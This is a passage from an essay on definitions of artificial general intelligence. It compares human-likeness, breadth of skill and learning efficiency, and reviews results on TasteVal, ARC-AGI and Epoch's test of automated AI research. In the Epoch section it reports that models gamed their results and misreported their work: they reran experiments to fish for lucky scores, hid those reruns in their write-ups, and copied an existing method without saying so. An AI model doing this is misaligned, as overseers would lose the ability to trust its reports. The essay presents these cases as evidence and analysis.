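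Twenty-four people with relevant research experience, at least two for each task, worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and compared how much computing a model and the expert who made that attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

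They tested 20 models, most of them six times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This means roughly that it needed 17 hours of experiments to get as far as the best expert did in 40. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring the experts on the same seven made almost no difference. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which must have been salary. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

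This is strong evidence that a model can direct a series of experiments at least as efficiently as a good researcher when the problem and the measure of success are clear. It isn't evidence of a similar lead in the quality of the final results, which improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months relative to the experts'.

People had also supplied the problem, the data, the scoring program and the rules. To see how much the scores mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with scores. The models worked around the missing scores partly by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built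 one from public data meant to resemble the hidden set, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 final submissions by originality, and none, including the winners, contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. Nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Of these, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered a part. The lack of new components therefore doesn't show that the models can only recombine what people have invented. Forty hours on a well-defined problem may not be enough to require or reward invention.

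*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of invention. The research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop a new post-training method that would beat SDPO, a strong existing method that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, 75 times as much as in TasteVal, and no internet access. The setup resembles Yudkowsky's experiment with the concept of three, in that people had an idea the system lacked and tested whether it could form that idea, or an equally good one, for itself.

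Sol achieved only 35% of SDPO's improvement, even on a generous assessment, and its method slowed training considerably. Epoch put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains from outside the permitted methods. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying methods it had already learned. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models made their work look better than it was. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own repeats out of its write-up.

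The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Both had the right idea but had trouble making it work, and neither matched the original paper.

Epoch's standard was severe in one way, because SDPO is a published success and many researchers with the same instructions and the same 3,000 hours would presumably have found nothing as good. Owen and Bye compared the models with the paper rather than with people attempting the same task, so the 15% figure doesn't measure how far the models are behind a typical researcher. The misleading write-ups count more against the models' independence. If a person has to check every result, the system still depends on correction, however good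 its best work is.

OpenAI has presented its progress more favourably. In July 2026 it said that Sol could post-train a smaller model, Luna, by itself, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026). Sol also scored 16.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's index of recursive self-improvement. This is compatible with Epoch's result, since post-training a model with known methods is different from inventing a better method.

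Choosing the problem is another part of redesign, and neither TasteVal nor Epoch tested it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. An unpublished proposal might be better than the published ones, so this comparison measures resemblance to human researchers more than quality. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those preferences only 77% of the time.

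Current systems don't meet the strictest version of the condition, which rules out any further help from their makers. They do much of the experimental work of redesign, but people still choose most of the problems, define success and check the results.

Even a fairly small human share could determine whether self-improvement continues without people. Jaffe and Sherburn applied their three-month trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining for most of the returns to better researchers that Cunningham's group considers plausible. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because they depend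 on results from eight small tasks carrying over to the largest laboratories. On these assumptions, though, a laboratory that had automated two thirds of its research spending could still be well short of the takeoff that Yudkowsky described in 2001.

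## What "similar to human intelligence" should mean

The definition of AGI doesn't mention people, but those who used it still compared machines with people. They cited people as proof that general intelligence is possible and measured machines against human ability, and some also treated the human mind as a design to copy. Accepting one of these uses doesn't require accepting the others.

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky pointed out that 750 megabytes of DNA can specify a physical system that learns and reasons, though he allowed that some barrier might keep human designers from matching it. Nearly everyone accepted this as proof that general intelligence is physically possible, but people who deny that human intelligence is general would not accept it. The proof doesn't show how much computing power a machine would need, and the 750 megabytes don't include what a child learns after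 birth.

Copying the design was more controversial. Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template" because it had fitted the human mind to hunting and gathering and to slow neurons. But he also warned against leaving out parts that only seem irrelevant. He cited evidence from brain damage that people use the brain's machinery for recognising faces to become experts at other fine visual distinctions too. A designer who left it out, thinking only a social animal needs it, might build a machine that could never learn to tell one warbler from another.

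Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, consider it neither necessary nor possible to copy people in every respect. They want cognitive science to explain what any intelligent system should do and why, but most of it describes what people do. A finding that people forget most of a word list within a day is useful to an AGI designer only if forgetting serves a purpose that a machine would share, such as keeping the more important memories easy to find.

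Opinions about using human intelligence as the standard were less stable. Gubrud's 1997 definition depended on it because he cared about machines that could replace people. Voss did not use it in 2002 but now measures his system against an educated remote worker. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected it in their 2007 preface, but Goertzel later co-wrote, with eleven others, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which made human ability the goal.

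### Five kinds of resemblance

Every AGI project borrows something from human intelligence, so Wang and colleagues think the real problem is "where the similarity lies". Wang distinguishes five kinds of similarity and uses them to sort definitions of AI in general. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) explains how researchers would measure intelligence under each. The table adds a chess example of each.

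| Respect | Example from AI research | Version for chess |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Models of the brain's neurons and connections | A simulation of a grandmaster's brain |
| Behaviour | Programs that try to pass the Turing test | Maia, a program trained to play the moves a person of a given strength would play, mistakes included |
| Capability | IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and DeepMind's AlphaGo | Deep Blue |
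| Function | Systems with a list of mental abilities, such as memory and planning, that researchers check one by one | A program that perceives the board, recalls past games and plans ahead |
| Principle | Legg and Hutter's measure, or Wang's own reasoning system, NARS | A program that learns chess from whatever games and time it has, and could learn another game in the same way |

These aims can conflict. Removing Maia's blunders would make it more capable but less like a person. A perfect simulation of a weak player's brain would lose to a free chess app but still count as a success for the first approach.

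Wang concludes that projects with different aims can't be compared on intelligence. This is true insofar as each project means something different by the word, but their systems can still be compared on a particular job. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs doesn't need to consider that only one team was imitating the brain.

### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

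Wang wants machines to resemble people in the principle they work by, which he takes to be adaptation. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a general-purpose capacity to adapt to the environment "when working with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system in this position has finite memory and processing power. It must always be open to new tasks, deal with them in real time, and learn from its own experience. Ambulance dispatchers work under these conditions. They have a few vehicles and limited attention, they can't choose which emergencies people report, they must decide in time to save the patient, and they learn from experience which roads flood.

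Wang's definition excludes most software. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses has a procedure that always works and enough time to run it, so Wang counts it as ordinary computer science. He accepts that, odd as it sounds, a conventional program's answer is better than an intelligent system's whenever both are available. The definition excludes AIXI because it has unlimited computing power. It also excludes Deep Blue, which had limited resources but accepted only one kind of task and did not learn during its games.

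Like Voss, Wang judges a system's intelligence by what it "can learn to do". He uses S(t) to score how well a system solves problems at time t. The rate at which the score rises, S′(t), indicates the system's intelligence. This rate is zero for ordinary software. In most machine learning, the score rises during training and then levels off, so the rate falls to zero. In the kind of system Wang wants, the score keeps rising at a roughly constant rate.

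Suppose one program scores 90 out of 100 on a set of problems and never improves, while another starts at 20 and gains four points a month. By Wang's measure, the second is more intelligent from the start, even though the first is the better tool for almost a year and a half.

The rate of improvement in this example also depends on how the test is designed. After 20 months the second program reaches 100 and its rate drops to zero, although nothing about the program has changed. Somebody has to keep adding harder problems and decide how many points each is worth. Wang accepts that no single test can settle how intelligent a system is and that any choice of problems introduces some bias, so he wants many tests, on varied problems, repeated over time.

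Wang cites IQ in support, which psychologists once calculated by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. This ratio is a sort of average learning rate, but modern IQ tests have dropped it and compare people with others of their age. Wang's better point is that the comparison works for people because they start life with similar abilities. Two computer systems may start with completely different ones, so a high score on one occasion is weak evidence of how fast either can learn.

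Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* includes a thought experiment about aliens. Most people think it makes sense to call an alien intelligent, although nobody expects it to have human habits or skills. To find out whether it was intelligent, we would check whether it could adapt to situations new to it. It would be ridiculous to ask whether it could pass for a person in conversation. This is a strong objection to defining intelligence by human behaviour. It is a weaker objection to defining intelligence by capability, since we could also judge the alien by how well it did difficult tasks of its own, such as building the ship it came in.

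Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a good definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. His own definition is simple, but it departs a long way from common usage because it excludes much of what everyone calls AI. Peter Stone's reply, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), praised Wang's argument but, as its title indicates, favored a less exclusive definition. Stone was thinking of the whole field, however. The narrowness matters less for AGI, since the people who coined that name also wanted to exclude most existing programs.

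### Objections to the human yardstick

Yudkowsky argued in his 2002 paper that the idea of "human-equivalence" was anthropocentric. Machines and brains differ so much in hardware and design that he saw no reason to expect an AI to have a human balance of abilities. He called human-equivalent AI a "chimera", both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid.

He also argued that an AI would not stay at the human level for long, even if it passed through it. People see human-level intelligence around them because humans are the first species clever enough to study the matter. That doesn't mean evolution had reached a limit. He thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if any limit lay exactly at the human level.

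Current AI strongly supports his argument about the balance of abilities. In his argument about timing, he is right that human ability is no natural limit, but AI can still take a long time to get from an ordinary person's level to the best person's. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Progress may be faster in AI research. On Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the efficiency of leading models at directing experiments doubles about every three months. At that rate, successive models would need only about six months to go from half an expert's efficiency to twice as much.

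Yudkowsky did make some comparisons with humans. He called an AI "infrahuman" if it had the same basic character as a person but was much less intelligent, and suggested testing for this by asking whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind. This is a poor test, because some people had already thought they recognised a mind in ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned its users' statements into questions.

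The preface to the 2007 book makes a narrower complaint about the name. Several AI conferences had begun holding workshops on "Human-Level Intelligence", which Goertzel and Pennachin welcomed as a challenge to narrow AI. But they doubted that anyone could define the term for machines very unlike people, and thought the mathematics of Hutter and his colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a more meaningful statement of the ultimate goal. In his talk that year, Goertzel (2007) said he understood "human-like", but that "human level" was poorly defined for a radically different mind. He added that it set the goal too low, because people aren't very intelligent compared with all possible minds. These two complaints are somewhat at odds, because calling a level low requires a scale on which to place it.

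Some established AI researchers rejected the notion of human-level AI. *What is Intelligence?*, published by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, collects three of their remarks. Pat Hayes, a former president of the field's main scientific society, would not estimate when human-level AI would arrive because he did not accept the notion as meaningful. William Uther said that "human level AGI" was not well defined, and Alan Bundy said that the concept was not "well formed". The remarks include no reasons, so they are better evidence of unease among experts than of a flaw in the notion.

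MIRI replies that imprecise terms can be useful, and gives "self-driving car" as an example. It is unclear whether the term covers a car that follows a buried cable, or one that steers itself only along a route programmed turn by turn. Yet engineers made progress for decades without agreeing on where "self-driving" began. In 1995, a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip.

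The comparison is fair, but a vague goal did the engineers less harm because they could agree on what counted as progress. They knew that 99% of a trip was better than 98%, and that fewer accidents were better than more. AI researchers also have plenty of precise measures, but MIRI acknowledges in a note that it is difficult to know how much progress on any of them contributes to AGI.

### Nilsson's answer

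In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, argued that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks that people do for pay, and suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Researchers could then measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do, according to Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

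This makes "human-level" measurable without a theory of intelligence. It also avoids most complaints about the phrase, because an employer can judge a receptionist's work whether or not the receptionist thinks like a person. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal for a similar reason. They thought people's abilities were too varied to measure comprehensively, and that the lack of a common framework for comparing results was the main obstacle to AGI research.

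The fraction still depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and 80 of them are desk jobs that together employ 40% of workers. A machine that can do all the desk jobs covers 80% of occupations but only 40% of employment. Nilsson's fraction also changes over time because some jobs disappear. He dealt with part of this problem by asking only whether machines *could* do a job, regardless of whether employers had automated it.

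The larger problem is that the fraction of jobs a system can do measures performance, not learning. A set of separate programs, one for each job, would get full marks. Nilsson instead argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with a limited set of built-in abilities and that people could teach any of thousands of jobs. Adams and colleagues made this explicit in their first requirement, that new tasks must not require reprogramming. The agent may change its own structure as it develops, but a programmer may not change it. They compared the reprogramming Watson would need to work in insurance to brain surgery on a person starting a new job.

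### Four tests and how AI does on them

MIRI's *What is AGI?* lists four tests in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student test and the employment test.

The Turing test measures imitation. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for passing a stricter version, in which a program had to fool half the judges during 30 minutes of conversation that included sound and pictures, but nobody won the prize.

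Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran a test close to Turing's version, with five-minute text conversations. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a young person who used slang. With only basic instructions, judges chose it 36% of the time. The model's knowledge and reasoning were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the role it played.

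Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observes that this success barely made the news, and treats this as part of a habit of moving the standard whenever a machine meets it. That habit is only part of the explanation here, because critics objected to the Turing test long before any machine could pass it. In 1995, Hayes co-wrote a paper calling the test harmful, and Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005) reports that critics found it too dependent on behaviour and language. They had good reason to object, since the program that won the first Loebner contest, in 1991, owed some of its success to fake typing errors.

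The coffee test measures performance in an unfamiliar place. A robot has to go into an ordinary American house, find the coffee and the machine, work out what the buttons do and make a cup. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever do this, and Goertzel and his colleagues turned the prediction into a test. The test also involves some learning if the robot has never seen that model of coffee machine.

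Robots have managed parts of the coffee test. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though not reliably. In November a later version made espresso for 13 hours on a professional machine that the company had trained it to use. To pass the test, a robot would have to work out how to use an unfamiliar machine in an unfamiliar kitchen.

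Goertzel's robot college student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as people and get a degree. It comes closest to measuring learning, because a student is supposed to gain new knowledge during the course. Language models can now pass degree-level exams, and Johnson, reporting for the University of California on a 2026 article in *Nature*, also cites gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. But these models learned the material before the exam was set, from text that probably included the textbooks, so their results don't show that they can learn a subject by taking a course. Testing that would require a course on something absent from their training, such as a newly invented language.

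Results on the employment test depend on whether it covers tasks or whole jobs. OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals on separate tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025, expert graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's 48% of the time, and in December OpenAI reported 71% for a newer model. The Remote Labor Index tests entire freelance projects, and in October 2025 the best system completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a great deal since, but a job still involves more than a set of separate tasks. Even in TasteVal, people chose the problems and defined success.

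Software already does much of the work of the programmers and financial examiners on Nilsson's list. The list's housekeeping cleaners and roofers' helpers are safer from automation because their work requires a robot with considerable dexterity.

MIRI's order of difficulty has turned out to be wrong. It ranked the coffee test as easier than a university degree, as almost anyone judging by human ability would, but machines reached degree-level exams first.

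### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, calls an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles that of the people judging it, and otherwise "strange". It can be outwardly familiar, by doing what people do, or inwardly familiar, by doing it in the same way. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make, because it did not evolve, has no body to feed and runs on different hardware. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, uses the more common term for such an uneven profile, "jagged". It quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared ChatGPT's arrival to that of a space alien.

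Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people notice no difference, yet an image classifier that used to recognise the object now gives an absurd answer, such as calling a strawberry a poodle. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers respond to real and consistent patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics often treat such mistakes as proof that a system understands nothing, since a person who made them would have something badly wrong with their sight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them instead to optical illusions. In one illusion, people reliably see two equal lines as unequal, and nobody thinks this disproves their general intelligence.

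They say only that a failure *on its own* proves little, and that qualification matters. Suppose a system solves a logic puzzle but fails when somebody changes the characters' names. The names don't affect the logic, so the failure suggests that the system was recalling an answer it had seen. If this happens with many puzzles, it is good evidence that the system can't solve new ones. Such repeated failures would cast doubt on the system's successes as well, whereas an odd mistake about a strawberry is a gap in one ability.

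High test scores are no better as proof that a machine's intelligence is similar to a human's. Davis, a computer scientist, explains that designers of human tests assume every test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also recognise a cup, follow a conversation in a noisy room and remember yesterday's work. Examiners therefore don't check for these abilities, but they would need to if the test-taker were a machine.

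This creates a problem for the *Nature* article whose opening is reprinted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). In the article, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argue that current AI has general intelligence. They don't require it to follow human models, and they point out that no individual person can do everything either. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they object to asking more of machines than of people, because we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

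The four scholars are right that we should not demand perfection or insist on examining a system's inner workings. But the same standard can require more tests of a machine than of a person. We accept a short conversation as evidence of a person's wide abilities because we have met millions of people and know which abilities usually accompany it. We have no comparable experience of machines, and we have already seen that they can have one ability while lacking others that usually accompany it in people. The scholars partly allow for this by relying on a large body of evidence rather than a single test. The more varied that evidence is, the less we have to assume that machines are like us.

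Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that human-level intelligence is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody measures machines against them. Vagueness is the most serious problem. Suppose a machine scores 90 out of 100 for law, 95 for mathematics and 10 for housework, while a person scores 70, 40 and 95 (all invented numbers). If the three count equally, the person has the higher average, about 68 to the machine's 65. If housework counts half as much as each of the others, the machine has the higher average, 76 to 63. Neither weighting is obviously correct, so there is no fact about which of them has reached the other's level.

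Comparing machines with people is still useful for particular kinds of work. In the same numbers, the machine is better at law and mathematics and worse at housework, however the tasks are weighted. A law firm can use the first comparison and a cleaning company the last without averaging across tasks. Nilsson's test remains useful if researchers report it job by job. Gubrud's question whether machines could replace people throughout an economy and an army also remains useful, because it concerns people as well as machines. Comparison with humans is the right way to find out which human work a machine can take over, but a bad way to find out how general the machine is, since it gives no credit for the thousand things a system could learn that no person ever does.

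Using human intelligence as a milestone in AI forecasts has become risky. Many forecasts assume that AI will progress from narrow to human-level and then to superhuman, and that the human-level stage will be recognisable. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that anyone who waits for AI to act just like a person may be caught off guard. A system could be far beyond people in most of the abilities that matter and still fail at an everyday task such as finding the coffee.

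## Whether wide skill is enough or new learning must be shown

The early definition of AGI requires a system to learn. Most definitions since 2018 require it to perform well over a wide range of work and give less weight to how it got its skills. A system that can already do nearly every desk job but can't learn a new one would be an AGI under some of the later definitions but not under the early one.

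### What the later definitions kept

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This requires breadth, because most valuable work covers many domains, but it doesn't mention learning. "Highly autonomous" describes how the systems work once they are running, so it doesn't rule out programmer supervision beforehand. A system that programmers had prepared separately for each job would still satisfy the charter, and the plural "systems" may even allow a different program for each job.

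OpenAI was describing its mission, so, like Gubrud, it defined AGI by the effects the machines would have on the world. It has since put less emphasis on the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 are increasingly about the present.

In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate a system's performance separately from its generality. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, while a "Virtuoso" matches the top 1%. To count as general, a system must reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks. These tasks include learning new skills, so the definition includes both breadth and a good part of the learning condition.

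"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI that people use as a tool to AI that acts as an independent agent. This scale describes how much a user hands over to the system, but not how much work programmers did to prepare it for the task, so it doesn't cover the original condition that the system work without programmer supervision.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues rated the systems of the time as "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of AGI. This is slightly too harsh, because they listed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level, and considered the best language models "Competent" only on some kinds of task.

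Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least equal to those of an educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They take ten broad abilities from it and give each 10% of the total:

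- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving what is in long-term memory
- vision
- hearing
- speed

A system that scores 100% is an AGI. Physical skills and specialised professional knowledge don't count. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

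This definition centres on breadth and gives learning little weight in the score. Storing new memories counts for ten of the 100 points, and "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, counts for one more. A system that did everything else perfectly but never retained anything would score 90%. It would not be an AGI, since that takes 100%, but anyone who saw only the score would think it was close.

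Hendrycks and colleagues set no limit on how much programmers may prepare a system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that their definition excludes autonomous agency and doesn't state whether prompted performance is enough. It is therefore unclear whether a model has passed if a tester has to reword an instruction three times before it succeeds.

### Skill and the practice behind it

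François Chollet made the main argument for judging systems by their learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by writing their own knowledge into the program or giving it practically unlimited practice, even if the system gets no better at anything else.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. A simplified version is:

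efficiency = skill gained × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising rises as the tasks differ more from what the system has practised. Chollet's formula expresses these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's K.

Two systems new to card games could learn the same one and both end up winning 60% of their games against the same opponents, one after 50 games of practice and the other after five million. A performance test would give them the same score. By Chollet's measure, the faster learner is up to 100,000 times as intelligent, depending on how much prior knowledge is counted along with the practice.

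If the rules of a game change, the quick learner needs another afternoon of practice, while the slow one may need another five million games. The extra practice hardly matters if the slow learner can play against itself on a fast computer, as AlphaZero did, but it is a serious problem if every attempt involves treating a patient or running a lathe.

If the quick learner's makers had written the strategies of 200 other card games into it, much of its speed would be their work. Chollet accounts for this by putting prior knowledge in the denominator along with experience. In 2002, Voss had already made learning skills his test, but he had no way to adjust for what each system knew at the start.

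Models with very different histories have achieved similar scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that grew out of Chollet's paper. Inkling, a general-purpose model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, scored 36.5%, according to the results page of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

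In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde explains how such a small model can work. Vakde trained a network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It saw about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. Each puzzle had its own learned label, so the network could use what the puzzles had in common while keeping their rules separate.

Vakde's model learned a lot from very little data, but it can only solve this one kind of puzzle, while a general-purpose model can also draft a letter or write a program. Learning efficiently on a single task is therefore no better a definition of AGI than being skilled at a single task. Chollet's definition avoids this problem only because it covers a range of tasks, which somebody has to choose.

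### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first ARC test with his paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. For example, a blue outline might be filled in with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that having read more gives little advantage.

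ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles that combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with the number people need when they first see the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

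| Test | Earlier results | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Most approaches below 20% until 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% for the winner of the 2025 competition | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% for the best model in March 2026 | 100% |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the early figures for the two puzzle tests. The competition tightly limits computing power, so its winners' scores are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI's model. Under those limits, the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose to 91.25% in the competition that ended in December 2026, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

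*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, called it the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence as of March. The best score was 7.78% in early July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% at the start of September.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. ARC Prize's staff write in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that they had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because a machine might solve a game but need far more exploration. GPT-6 Astra instead used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. But its best run cost about $19,000 in computing, while each participant was paid $115 for 90 minutes, long enough to attempt about nine games, plus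 $5 for each game completed.

Astra learns in a straightforward sense, since it starts a game without knowing what its actions do and ends up able to plan several moves ahead. In its notes, it used a shorthand it had made up for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the actions still to take. The model's parameters don't change while it plays. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that also learns a game only through its text input and its own files, where it writes down confirmed rules, guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse.

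How well a model learns in this way depends greatly on the software around it. ARC Prize reports results for the leading models in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, which the model's developer provides, also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% in the standard setup, where Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

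People would also learn more slowly if they forgot their reasoning after every move and kept only a notepad. The higher score seems the fairer measure of what these systems can learn, because the setup is the same for every game and nobody prepares the model for a particular one. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the notes alone.

The software that Zeng and colleagues built gives the model more help. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and then plan with it. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this software and 13.33% without it. But Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a low score, using the same model with more reasoning, and kept the better result. They also supplied a method of investigation that suits this whole family of games, and a system that relies on that method is less independent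 than one that finds it on its own.

ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet defined. It counts a system's experience in the game but not what the system learned beforehand, and current models have already had an enormous amount of training. Some of that may have been practice on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that even carefully made fixed tests lose their value as training data expands to target them. People also have years of prior experience, often including video games, and the test doesn't subtract that either. The result therefore shows how fast Astra learns a new game now, which is what a user would want to know, but not how much training it needed to become that quick.

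ARC Prize defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This keeps the early definition's learning condition and adds a human standard for breadth and speed. ARC Prize does not explicitly mention programmers, but a system that needed new code for each skill would hardly be as efficient as a person. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change the standard after seeing the result. It plans to release the next version, which is meant to test invention, in early 2027.

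### The case for performance

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same model. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg", evidently OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, said AGI was here.

One reason to judge AI by performance is that performance is easier to measure. A hospital can give a system a thousand scans and count the mistakes. To apply Chollet's formula, the hospital would also have to know what the system had seen before, and companies rarely publish that. Nor could anyone list every image that a 40-year-old radiologist has looked at. We usually choose a radiologist for being accurate and don't ask whether the training took five years or ten.

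A deeper argument is that training on very wide data may produce the ability to learn. A language model predicts text better if it can learn something new within a page. For example, if a story introduces an invented word in its first paragraph and uses it again in the tenth, a model that has learned the word will predict the tenth paragraph better. Training on billions of pages therefore rewards quick learning as well as knowledge of facts. If such training does produce the ability to learn, a system with wide enough skill will also have that ability, and there is no need to test for it separately.

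The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this argument. Astra's makers didn't prepare it for the individual hidden games, yet it learned them faster than most people do. But practice on similar games might explain some of its speed, and learning a game in one sitting doesn't require a model to retain what it learned for later use.

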